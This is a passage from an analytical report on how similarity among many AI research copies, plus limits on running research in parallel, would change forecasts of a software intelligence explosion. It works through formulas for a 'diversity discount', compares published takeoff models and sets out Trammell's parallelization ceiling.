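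*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* disputes some of this. Its reanalysis does not support the claim that the metaphors fell into two groups. It also points out that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and answers to the same question are naturally more alike than answers to different ones. Some extra similarity remained after a fairer comparison.

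The reanalysis also found that prompting can reliably make a model's answers more varied, so the chance that two answers match depends partly on the prompt. If half of all answers shared one idea, two randomly chosen answers would match at least 25% of the time, compared with 2% in the example with 50 ideas. But a metaphor is easier to repeat than a research plan with many parts, and an agent that runs experiments can change its plan when it sees the results. Using such a matching rate in a forecast would require measuring it on research projects, for both AI agents and equally able people.

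### What nobody has measured

No published experiment has measured the speed of research for both a large group of copies and an equally large group of varied researchers who are just as able. The discount is the difference between those two speeds, so every current value for it is a guess. Wen and colleagues come closest, but nine agents are too few to show whether the loss grows with the size of the group, as it does in the example with 50 ideas.

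The largest controlled comparison has 100 agents, while forecasts often start with hundreds of thousands. No one has measured λ for agents that share a fixed number of chips, as they would in a software intelligence explosion. Nearly all the experiments also use problems that can be scored automatically. When agents have to decide which problems are worth solving, a shared blind spot could do more damage, and there would be no automatic score to reveal it.

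Cost is one obstacle. Wang and colleagues needed 140 high-end GPUs for 12 hours to run a single team of 100 agents on one GPU-coding task. Testing groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 agents, with one 12-hour run for each group, would take about 24,600 agent-hours. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, that would cost about $540,000. Adding a varied group of each size would double the cost, and every group would need several runs to average out luck.

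## How can the loss from sameness be written into the equations?

To include a diversity discount, a modeler must choose a formula for how the loss changes as the number of copies grows. That choice can matter more than the size of the loss. With Forethought's median values, progress keeps accelerating under one formula even when copies waste five sixths of their labor, but stops accelerating under another when they waste one sixth.

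Three simple formulas for the loss are a constant fraction, a smaller exponent and a saturating count. Researchers use similar formulas for other purposes, but no published takeoff model applies them to the sameness of copies.

### Adding a discount to the law of motion

Under full automation, the number of copies N supplies the cognitive labor, and N grows in proportion to software quality S. A discount replaces N with a smaller effective number, E. This is how many equally able but varied researchers would contribute as much as the N copies do. Software then grows at the rate:

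g = constant · E^(λα) · S^(−β)

λ stays in the equation to cover ordinary duplicated effort. A modeler who measured λ on copies should keep N, because that λ already includes the loss from sameness.

Let ε be the percentage by which E rises when N rises by 1%. A 1% improvement in software raises N by 1% and E by ε%, so the growth rate changes by λαε − β percent. Growth accelerates if λαε is greater than β, which makes the returns to research:

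r = ε · λα/β

Without a discount, ε is 1, and Forethought's median values give an r of 1.2. Progress stops accelerating when ε falls below 1/1.2, or 0.83. At that point, doubling the number of copies raises the effective number by only 78%.

### A constant fraction

Suppose N copies always count as δN. If δ is 0.5, half of their work is wasted whether there are ten copies or ten million. A 1% rise in N still raises δN by 1%, so ε is 1 and r doesn't change.

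Chan and colleagues use a constant in the same position, setting research labor equal to the constant times software quality. The constant affects the pace of progress but not r, and they don't use it to represent sameness.

Progress slows by less than the labor shrinks, because δ^(λα) multiplies the growth rate. With λα at 0.3, wasting half the labor (δ = 0.5) makes progress 19% slower, and wasting 90% of it makes progress half as fast. Every doubling of software takes longer by the same factor, so with half the labor wasted, a series of doublings that would have taken 12 months takes almost 15.

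A modeler can easily count this loss twice. Forethought chooses the constants in its equations together so that they match the growth rate at the start of the simulation. If the estimate of that rate already allows for wasted work, the modeler shouldn't apply δ as well.

### A smaller exponent

If N copies count as N^θ, with θ below 1, then ε equals θ for any number of copies, and the returns to research, r, become θλα/β. If r would otherwise be 1.2, a θ of 0.9 lowers it to 1.08. A θ of 0.8 lowers it to 0.96, which is below 1, so progress slows down.

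Tadepalli's model has an exponent in this position, η, which measures how much more AI research labor the same chips supply as technology improves. Its returns to efficiency are λη/β, which θ would also multiply. The exponent γ in *Rebooting the Singularity* would have the same effect.

A constant fraction and a smaller exponent can give the same result at first. In one example from Forethought, a software intelligence explosion starts with 30,000 AI researchers and ends with 30 million. The first 30,000 count as about 5,400 with either an exponent (θ) of 0.83 or a constant fraction (δ) of 0.18. But the 30 million count as 1.7 million with the exponent and 5.4 million with the constant fraction. An experiment with a single group size couldn't distinguish the two formulas.

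An exponent can arise when a company keeps only the best of many attempts. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, studies people who try many statistical analyses and report the most favorable result. Suppose the results follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Each result then has a part that all the attempts share and a part of its own. Choosing the best attempt can't improve the shared part, so for large N the best of N attempts is on average about this many standard deviations above the mean:

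√(2(1 − ρ) · ln N)

If the quality of attempts is normally distributed, the best of N independent attempts is expected to be about √(2 · ln N) standard deviations above the mean. If each pair of attempts has correlation ρ, this falls to about √(2 · (1 − ρ) · ln N). Since (1 − ρ) · ln N equals ln N^(1−ρ), N correlated attempts are worth about N^(1−ρ) independent ones, so θ equals 1 − ρ. At a ρ of 0.01, 30,000 attempts are worth about 27,000 independent ones, and r stays at 1.19.

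θ could also change as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a constant λ of 3/4, but suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might start with the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. Later researchers would have to work on tasks that are harder to divide, so each increase in their number would help less than the last.

### A saturating count

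A saturating count has an upper limit, however many copies there are. The usual formula comes from survey research. Asking ten members of one household about their diet reveals less than asking ten strangers, because people who live together often eat the same food. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the correction for this, called the design effect, to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 book on surveys. Dividing the number of copies by the design effect gives:

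E = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

ρ is the average correlation between two copies' contributions. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always vary together.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive the formula for teams of language models. Suppose N copies estimate the same quantity, each estimate has variance v (a measure of how widely the estimates scatter), and every pair has correlation ρ:

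1. The average of the N estimates has variance v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.
2. The average of E independent estimates has variance v/E.
3. Setting these equal and solving for E gives the formula.

The derivation assumes that the copies are equally reliable, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the company averages their answers to one question. The last assumption is the hardest to defend for research.

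When ρ is 0.01, 30 copies count as about 23 and 900 count as about 90. The effective number of copies can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit when combining the forecasts of many similar experts.

To find r, suppose N rises by 1%. The top of the fraction rises by 1% and the bottom by Nρ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) percent. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

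ε = (1 − ρ) / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

ε is close to 1 for a few copies and falls towards 0 as their number grows. Starting from an r of 1.2, progress stops accelerating when 1.2 · ε equals 1, or:

N = 0.2 · (1 − ρ)/ρ

At a ρ of 0.01, this happens at about 20 copies. A threshold of 30,000 copies would require a ρ of roughly 0.000007.

At either threshold, the copies lose only about a sixth of their labor. The 20 copies count as almost 17 and the 30,000 count as about 25,000, so progress is only about 5% slower than without the discount. The discount has a larger effect on copies added later. If the 30,000 grew to 30 million and ρ stayed the same, the effective number would rise about sixfold, to 150,000, instead of a thousandfold.

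This table compares the effective numbers, with r in brackets:

| Copies | Constant fraction, δ = 0.5 | Smaller exponent, θ = 0.8 | Saturating count, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 (1.2) | 15 (0.96) | 23 (0.92) |
| 900 | 450 (1.2) | 231 (0.96) | 90 (0.12) |
| 30,000 | 15,000 (1.2) | 3,800 (0.96) | 99.7 (0.004) |

With 30 copies, the saturating count wastes the least labor but already has the lowest r. With 30,000 copies, software under this count improves almost as if the number of researchers were fixed, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before.

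### Copies that become less alike

ρ might not stay constant. Copies could specialize as their number grows, so that two randomly chosen copies have less in common. Bertalanič and Fortuna allow for this by setting ρ equal to c/N^b, where c and b are constants. The same formula then produces all three kinds of discount when N is large:

- If b is 0, the correlation never falls and E levels off at 1/c.
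- If b is between 0 and 1, E is about N^b/c, which is a smaller exponent with θ equal to b.
- If b is 1, E is about N/(1 + c), which is a constant fraction.

Progress would keep accelerating from an r of 1.2 only if b were greater than 0.83, which means the correlation would have to fall by at least 44% each time the number of copies doubled.

Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated b for teams of up to 30 agents, mostly small language models, that answered test questions. On multiple-choice questions, b was close to 0. On mathematics problems, b was about 0.25 when agents revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. In that setup, 30 agents gave about as much variety as six independent ones. When the agents could read each other's answers, b fell to almost 0 and the variety leveled off at the equivalent of about 1.8 independent agents.

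These numbers would rule out an intelligence explosion if they applied to research. But a test question has one correct answer, so capable agents should agree on it.

Agreement on correct answers can also inflate measurements of ρ. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography, and their answers had a correlation of about 0.52. By the design-effect formula, the five count as only about 1.6 independent models. But the correlation was calculated across relevant and irrelevant packages together. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that this makes accurate models look too similar, because they all correctly accept some items and reject others. A takeoff model would need the correlation between copies' mistakes, or the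 chance that they repeat an idea.

### Which formula suits which cause

A constant fraction fits the loss from a habit that wastes the same share of every copy's time. If each copy spends a tenth of its experiments on the same useless check, the company loses a tenth of its experiments no matter how many copies it runs.

Repeated ideas are harder to classify because the loss depends on how many ideas there are and how popular each one is. In the earlier example, copies choose from 50 equally likely ideas, so the number of distinct ideas levels off at 50. Setting ρ to the 2% chance of a match gives the same limit, but the formula's count approaches it more slowly. For 100 copies, the formula gives 34, while the copies would propose about 43 distinct ideas.

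An exponent fits better if a few ideas are very popular and the supply of rare ones is endless. In that case, additional copies keep finding new ideas, but less and less often. Suppose the second most popular idea is a quarter as likely as the first, the third is a ninth as likely as the first, and so on. A hundred copies would propose about 13 distinct ideas, and 400 would propose about 27. Quadrupling the copies roughly doubles the number of ideas, so θ is about 0.5.

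A saturating count is a suitable way to model shared blind spots when many copies judge the same thing, such as whether an experiment's result is real. Averaging their judgments removes the errors that differ between copies but leaves the error they share.

### When copies work on different tasks

A saturating count can be far too pessimistic, because most research labor isn't spent averaging answers to one question. If 100 copies each try to fix a different bug, and each has a 50% chance of success, they fix 50 bugs on average, whether or not their successes are independent. If the copies are so alike that they all succeed or all fail, they fix either 100 bugs or none. This makes the total less predictable without lowering the average, but the design-effect formula would count these identical copies as one researcher.

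Even on a single problem, the loss depends on how the company uses the answers. If ρ is 0.01 and the company keeps only the best attempt, 30,000 copies are equivalent to about 27,000 independent copies by Biau's formula. If it averages their answers, they are equivalent to about 100. McCaul (2026), in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, argues more generally that adding members to a group has a different effect when the group averages their responses than when it takes a majority vote.

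Bertalanič and Fortuna also have a version of the formula for teams made up of several groups. They use it for teams that mix different language models, but it works equally well for copies divided by task. If n copies work on each task, the effective number is:

E = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁ + (N − n)ρ₂)

ρ₁ is the correlation between copies on the same task, and ρ₂ is the correlation between copies on different tasks. Suppose a company divides 30,000 copies among 1,000 unrelated tasks, with 30 copies on each. If ρ₁ is 0.01 and ρ₂ is 0, they count as about 23,000 instead of 100. If the company also finds new tasks as quickly as it adds copies, the discount is a constant fraction of 0.78, and r returns to 1.2.

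But the tasks have to be nearly unrelated. If all the copies share a mistaken belief about which methods work, it could affect every task at once. Raising ρ₂ from 0 to just 0.0001 cuts the effective number from 23,000 to 7,000. It also brings back an upper limit of 10,000, unless better technology makes the copies' work less alike.

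## How much do forecasts change when the discount changes?

Nobody has published a takeoff forecast both with and without a diversity discount. Forecasters have tried different values of λ, though, and anyone can add a discount to the published equations. Even an extreme penalty moves the date of full automation by only a few years, but a fairly small one can determine whether progress accelerates afterwards.

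The earliest test used Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model. The reviewer who thought its default penalty of 0.7 was too mild replaced it with 0.1, based on Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 estimates for machine learning, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.13. This moved the date when AI could do every task from 2040 to 2045. Another participant made the same change and found a delay of two years with the model's aggressive settings and three years with the participant's own.

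This was a drastic change, since 100 times the research input makes progress 25 times as fast at 0.7 but only 1.6 times as fast at 0.1. The dates moved so little because companies in the model also spend more on computing power each year, so AI keeps improving even if extra research adds almost nothing.

The test also exaggerates the effect of a diversity discount, because Davidson's model applies the penalty to all research input. The second participant objected that a tool that doubles every researcher's speed doesn't add any parallel work. The dates are also outdated, and they describe the years before full automation, when people still do much of the research. Similarity between copies should matter most after full automation, when copies do all of the research.

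### A smaller jump, or no acceleration

In Forethought's example of 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, with α at 0.5, progress speeds up by:

30^(0.5λ) · 30^0.5

Forethought published the speed-up only for a λ of 0.6. The other rows below use the same formula with lower values of λ. They keep β at 0.25, so the copies become less useful without ideas becoming easier to find.

The last column is a rough calculation of how long three years of AI progress would then take. Forethought assumes that software has been doubling every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress, so software would have to double 24 times to produce three years of progress on its own. The calculation leaves out the physical limits on software.

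| λ | Initial speed-up | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 1.2 | 97% | 3.3 months |
| 0.5 | 13 | 1.0 | 100% | 5.6 months |
| 0.4 | 11 | 0.8 | 104% | 10 months |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.6 | 107% | 20 months |
| 0 (extra copies add nothing) | 5.5 | 0 | 119% | 15 years |

Cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the initial jump 29% smaller. It also makes progress gradually slow down instead of speeding up. Each doubling of software takes about 4% longer than the one before, so the pace doesn't halve until software has doubled 20 times. By then the company has already made most of the three years of progress. A software intelligence explosion in the strict sense doesn't happen at a λ of 0.4, but people outside the company would still see three years of progress in less than one year.

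The bottom row is too pessimistic because Forethought counts every software improvement after the initial jump as extra copies, so a λ of 0 would make even gains in speed and ability worthless.

Acceleration is also temporary in Forethought's median case, because r falls steadily as software nears its physical limits. It starts at 1.2 and reaches 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. A discount that lowered the starting value of r to 1 would remove this accelerating phase, and progress would begin slowing immediately.

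### Why Forethought's simulations miss this

Forethought runs simulations that draw the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the physical limits at random from ranges it considers plausible. In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years do.

Because the simulations draw r and p independently, a lower p changes how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. For example, halving p from 0.3 to 0.15 has these effects:

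- If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 98% as long as the one before instead of 97%, so progress accelerates more slowly.
- If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 103% as long instead of 105%, so progress slows down less.

Lowering p to represent copies that think alike would therefore produce slower progress in some simulations and, after the same initial jump, faster progress in others. It wouldn't change the share of simulations in which progress accelerates.

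Forethought defends its method by arguing that its best evidence is about r, so any change in λα should come with a matching change in β. It grants that a more sophisticated method is possible but doesn't expect one to change the results much.

This is a good defense when the uncertainty is about human researchers, because their λ and β together produced the historical record, but it fails for a discount that applies only to AI. Humans made the past progress, so learning that AI copies think alike gives us no new evidence about how quickly ideas were getting harder to find. β should therefore stay the same, and r and p should fall together.

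Suppose that N copies are worth N^θ varied researchers, so that both r and p are multiplied by θ. Forethought draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in which equal percentage changes are equally likely. That is enough to calculate how often progress would accelerate at first:

| θ | Gain in effective researchers from doubling the copies | Share of simulations that accelerate at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 100% | 58% |
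| 0.9 | 87% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 27% |

Forethought published only the first of these shares, which it rounds to 60%. The others are calculations from its range. A modest discount changes the odds by a few percentage points, because many of the simulated values of r are far above or below 1.

If the copies instead waste a constant fraction of their labor, r doesn't change and everything takes longer. In 41% of the published simulations, three years of progress fit into four months. If everything took three times as long, that progress would fit into 12 months in those same simulations, so the chance of three years of progress in one year would fall from 57% to 41%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year would fall from 18% to 12%.

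At Forethought's median p of 0.3, the copies would have to waste about 97% of their labor to slow progress that much. A loss that grows with the number of copies could change Forethought's conclusion much more easily than a constant loss, which would have to be very large.

### A forecast without an initial jump

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate, leaving out any jump when automation begins and possible bottlenecks from computing power and data. Software at first doubles every 4.5 months, about as fast as training efficiency has improved recently. With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the growth rate is proportional to software quality raised to the power λ − β, or 0.39. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

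A discount on AI copies would lower λ and leave β unchanged. The next table shows how long the tenfold increase in pace would then take, though only the 17-month figure is a published result. Since a λ of 1.40 would mean no parallelization penalty, the last column repeats the calculation with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.43, which have the same ratio of λ to β.

| Cut in λ for AI copies | Starting from λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Starting from λ = 0.60, β = 0.43 |
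|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 37 months |
| 10% | 25 months | 57 months |
| 20% | 55 months | 126 months |
| 28% | Never | Never |

A cut of a fifth more than triples the wait, even though λ is still above 1, because acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which falls from 0.39 to 0.11. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, and the pace increases tenfold after about 30 doublings instead of 8.5. A cut of 28% reduces the difference to zero, so software continues to double about every 4.5 months, as it does today. With a 50% cut, each doubling would take 24% longer than the one before.

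The same discount reduces the speedup more here than in Forethought's model, where the initial jump makes progress much faster even if progress never accelerates afterward. Without that jump, all of the speedup has to come from acceleration.

The two columns have the same threshold because the ratio of λ to β is the same. The times are very different, however. Replacing the implausible λ of 1.40 with a typical penalty for human researchers delays the tenfold pace by 20 months, while a 10% discount on the original value delays it by only 8 months.

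### How large a discount would stop acceleration?

Acceleration stops when θ falls below 1/r, so the discount needed to stop it depends on the forecaster's estimate of r. Tadepalli collects most of the estimates below, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Estimate | r without a discount | Cut in the exponent that stops acceleration | Minimum gain from doubling the copies for progress to keep accelerating |
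|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | Progress already slows down | More than 100% |
| Efficiency, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 7% | 91% |
| Forethought's median | 1.2 | 17% | 78% |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 21% | 73% |
| Average of three fields, Chan and colleagues | 1.39 | 28% | 65% |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 47% | 44% |

Progress would stop accelerating under Tadepalli's estimate even if doubling the copies raised their effective number by 90%, but it would keep accelerating under the estimate for language models even if doubling them raised that number by only 50%. The experiments on AI agents so far are too small to show whether the increase for a large workforce would be above or below these percentages.

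Tadepalli's forecast calculates the returns directly from growth rates, so λ cancels out and a different value for human researchers wouldn't change the result. A discount that applies only to AI labor wouldn't cancel out, and a θ of 0.8 would lower the median efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.86.

If the spread of Tadepalli's simulated returns is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the share that meets the efficiency condition would fall from 56% to about 36%. Explosions also require fast enough progress in capability, so they would occur in at most about 36% of the simulations, compared with 49% without the discount. The returns to capability have more room to fall because their baseline is 3.45.

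### How this compares with other uncertainties

Tadepalli measures how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if we knew each input exactly. Knowing how fast AI efficiency is improving would remove 45% of it, and knowing how fast research input is growing would remove 11%. An explosion never occurs in the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but occurs in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. The inputs don't include a diversity discount, but a θ of 0.8 would change the chance of an explosion much less than moving from the fastest fifth to the slowest.

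Forethought's median r of 1.2 is itself the result of several large corrections. It started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and then made these changes:

1. It doubled r to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable.
2. It raised r to 4 for improvements made after the initial training.
3. It lowered r to 3 because the computing power available for experiments would stop growing.
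4. It lowered r to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers on which to find new methods.
5. It lowered r to 1.2 because returns would probably get worse by 2030.

Each of these corrections changed r by at least a quarter, and several depend on rough judgments. A discount that lowered r from 1.2 to 1 would be a smaller change than any of them. It could be decisive only because the other corrections happened to leave r so close to 1.

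One of Forethought's alternative simulations gives a rough idea of the effect of a larger r. It raises the median r to 1.7, but it also introduces AI research gradually and starts software further from its limits. Together, these changes raise the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%.

The computing power available for experiments could affect forecasts more than the discount does. In Forethought's main model, enough additional thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which it can't, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

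Giving labor and experiments equal weight in that formula roughly reproduces this limit, so we can use it to repeat the earlier calculation for 30 times as many researchers at 30 times the speed:

| | Forethought's formula | Formula with a compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up at λ = 0.6 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Speed-up at λ = 0.4 | 11 | 6.3 |

At a λ of 0.6, the bottleneck halves the initial jump. With the bottleneck in place, cutting λ to 0.4 lowers the jump by only another sixth. Even with no discount, the bottleneck stops progress from accelerating, because labor becomes so plentiful compared with experiments that α, the weight of additional labor, falls from 0.5 to about 0.25. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, r is then only about 0.6.

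The evidence for such a bottleneck is mixed. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labor can replace computing power in research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labor was a good substitute in the version of their model that measured computing power directly, but hardly a substitute at all in the version that measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If the second version is right, a fixed number of chips would prevent an explosion even if every copy had original ideas.

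Even the milder bottleneck in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* divides the returns by three, which is a much bigger change than most of the discounts considered here. A discount would have the same effect on r if θ were a third, in which case doubling the copies would add only 26% to their effective number.

The data on past software progress have problems too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some forecasts used estimates that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But much of the measured progress may have come from better data, or from a few methods that help mainly when companies train larger models. If progress depends on those methods, an explosion looks less likely, because the number of chips wouldn't be growing during one.

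The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also been sensitive to choices other than λ. Its December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than its previous model did. The group attributed about two years of that delay to modeling a smaller effect from partly automated research, including diminishing returns it had previously left out. Adding computing power for experiments to the model accounted for about one year, slower projected growth in computing power and staff for another, and updated parameter values for the rest. The total delay is as large as the one from the extreme penalty in Davidson's model.

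The AI Futures Project also estimated how likely a taste-only singularity is after full automation. This likelihood doesn't depend on λ. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research takes 20% longer than the one before, so the singularity doesn't happen, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter.

Forecasters also disagree about how much the time needed to train new models matters. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, when progress is ten times as fast, software doubles about every two weeks, far less time than the largest training runs now take. Ord criticizes standard models for leaving out a delay that includes training. Forethought tested a version of its model in which companies use some of their software improvements to shorten training runs, and the chance of three years of progress in one year changed by only about one percentage point. That version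 assumes that companies can keep shortening the runs as fast as necessary. If they can't, progress would eventually have to wait for training to finish, and making the copies more varied wouldn't shorten that wait.

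## Is there a limit to how many copies can be used at once?

A constant λ sets no upper limit on the pace of progress. Suppose software doubles every three months and λ is 0.6. The law of motion then implies that a company with 7 million times the researchers and computing power could double its software in ten minutes. Another 46-fold increase in both would cut that to one minute. A lower λ would require larger increases, but large enough ones could still produce any pace.

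Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He sets out an alternative in a July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, and summarizes it in his report for Epoch AI. His example is a factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. The engineers have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

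Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's paper when they warn about very large workforces. They add that the usual equations fail at the extreme, because they imply that infinite labor would produce infinite progress in finite time. In reality, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast.

### A ceiling on useful copies

Trammell's model adds another input, parallelization technology, which is anything that lets researchers divide a project, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, would also count. Effective research input is the smaller of the raw research input and the amount that current parallelization technology can handle.

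That amount is the parallelization ceiling. It isn't a fixed physical limit, since engineers with better tools and robots might one day rebuild the whole factory quickly.

Trammell's report describes the model in words. For a workforce of N equally fast copies, a simple way to write it in the notation used so far is:

E = min(N, P)

g = constant · E^(λα) · S^(−β)

P is the ceiling on how many copies can be used at once, and E is the smaller of N and P. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million equally able copies, but its tools can coordinate only 30,000. With λα at 0.3, progress becomes 2.8 times as fast, compared with 7.9 times without the ceiling. With ten million copies, progress would still be only 2.8 times as fast, compared with 16 times under the usual equation. A real limit would probably set in more gradually.

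### The three cases

Whether progress accelerates after that depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the number of copies by 1% and the ceiling by q%. Once the copies outnumber the ceiling, software grows at the rate:

g = constant · S^(λαq − β)

Growth then accelerates only if q is greater than β/(λα), which equals 1/r. Trammell describes three cases:

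- **The ceiling rises at least as fast as research input.** Here q is 1 or more. If the ceiling starts above the number of copies, it never matters, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.
- **The ceiling rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier.** Here q is between 1/r and 1. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- **The ceiling rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth.** Here q equals 1/r. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

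The equation measures the technological frontier by the labor needed to keep software growing at a constant rate, so that the frontier can be compared with the ceiling. This labor rises as S^(1/r). If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, growth slows down.

With Forethought's median values, the results are:

| q | Rise in the ceiling when software doubles | Length of each doubling of software compared with the one before |
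|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 99% |
| 0.83 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 107% |

The middle case is narrow here because r is only 1.2. If r were 1.89, the estimate for language models, the middle case would cover every q from 0.53 to 1.

Once the copies outnumber the ceiling, q has the same effect on r as the exponent θ used earlier for a diversity discount. But θ applies from the start, whereas a ceiling may not affect the first part of a takeoff. Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues make the general point that acceleration needn't last, because feedback loops can weaken when an input becomes scarce. With Forethought's values and a q of 0.5, the total strength of the feedback loops would be 1.05 before the copies reach the ceiling and 0.9 once they exceed it.

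A high starting ceiling could matter as much as a fast-rising one. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. If q was 0.5 and the ceiling started at ten times the number of copies, the copies would reach it after software had doubled about 6.6 times. If the ceiling started at a thousand times their number, they would reach it after 20 doublings. By Forethought's measure, three years of AI progress is 24 doublings of software, so with the higher starting ceiling, most of that progress would happen before the ceiling had any effect.

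The value of q also depends on what the copies work on. Trammell treats raising the ceiling as a research problem with its own constraints, so a company can't get rid of the ceiling just by assigning all its idle copies to build better tools. Suppose a fixed share of the usable copies does this work, and their progress follows the same kind of law of motion, with exponents μ and ν in place of λα and β. Once the copies outnumber the ceiling, E equals P, and the ceiling grows at the rate:

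constant · P^(μ − ν)

If μ is greater than ν, the ceiling rises faster and faster, and software progress eventually accelerates with it. If μ is smaller, the rise slows down. Forecasters would therefore need to know the returns to research on coordination and testing tools as well as the returns to AI research in general.

### Experiments that must run in sequence

Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. One is that experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning some computations can't begin until others finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each one takes just as long. Shortening an experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

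More chips wouldn't let a company avoid this by trying every possible model at once. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

A much smaller example shows how little brute force helps. Suppose a training method involves 30 yes-or-no choices, each experiment takes three days, and researchers can't judge a choice until they have made all the earlier ones correctly. Testing both options for one choice at a time takes 90 days. With about 1,000 experiments at once, researchers can test every combination of ten choices and finish in 9 days. With a million at once, they need 6 days. The last thousandfold increase makes the work only 1.5 times as fast,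 which corresponds to a λ of 0.06. Brute force would be harder still in a software intelligence explosion, because the number of chips wouldn't grow.

But if the 30 choices don't affect each other, researchers can test them all separately in the first three days. The number of useful copies therefore depends on how improvements interact. Trammell's paper suggests testing larger groups of agents. It also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT's training to find out which ones people could have discovered at the same time and which depended on earlier discoveries.

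Ord's argument about the time each trip around the feedback loop takes also concerns sequence, but it limits how often AI can improve itself, not how many researchers can work on each improvement. Suppose a system starts with a quality of 1, and each trip adds the square of its current quality. Over five trips, its quality rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The equivalent equation for continuous improvement would reach infinity by the end of the first trip. A minimum time for each trip therefore rules out infinite growth but still allows growth much faster than exponential. Trammell's ceiling could also prevent this faster-than-exponential growth by limiting how much research goes into each trip.

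### Where sameness enters

Trammell's other reason for a ceiling is the difficulty of coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and combine their work. Good software can help with all of this, but it can't spread the copies across more research directions than they can think of.

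The earlier example with a shared list has the same form as Trammell's model. N copies that share the same 50 possible ideas propose min(N, 50) of them, so copies beyond the 50th add no new ideas. The varied group's limit is 1,000 ideas.

How much this matters depends on the other limits. The next table compares 200 varied researchers with 200 copies. Each group uses a shared list, and its tools limit how many ideas it can test at once.

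| Ideas the tools can test at once | Ideas tested by the varied group | Ideas tested by the copies | Loss from sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 200 | 50 | 75% |

When testing is the tightest limit, more variety doesn't increase the number of ideas tested, though it might improve the choice of which to test. As testing tools improve, the shortage of different ideas becomes the tighter limit, and the diversity discount grows. Better simulators or faster experiments could therefore help a varied workforce more than one made up of near-identical copies.

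Trammell discusses the variety of AI teams separately, as one of several ways automation could affect research besides adding researchers. But if copies run out of different plans, their similarity also lowers the limit on how many can be used at once. A modeler who included this effect in P shouldn't also discount for it separately.

### Why history reveals little about the ceiling

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has been the more important limit. If he is right, nearly all the historical data come from below the ceiling, where E equals N and P has no effect. Those data would look the same whether the ceiling was twice the number of researchers or 2,000 times that number.

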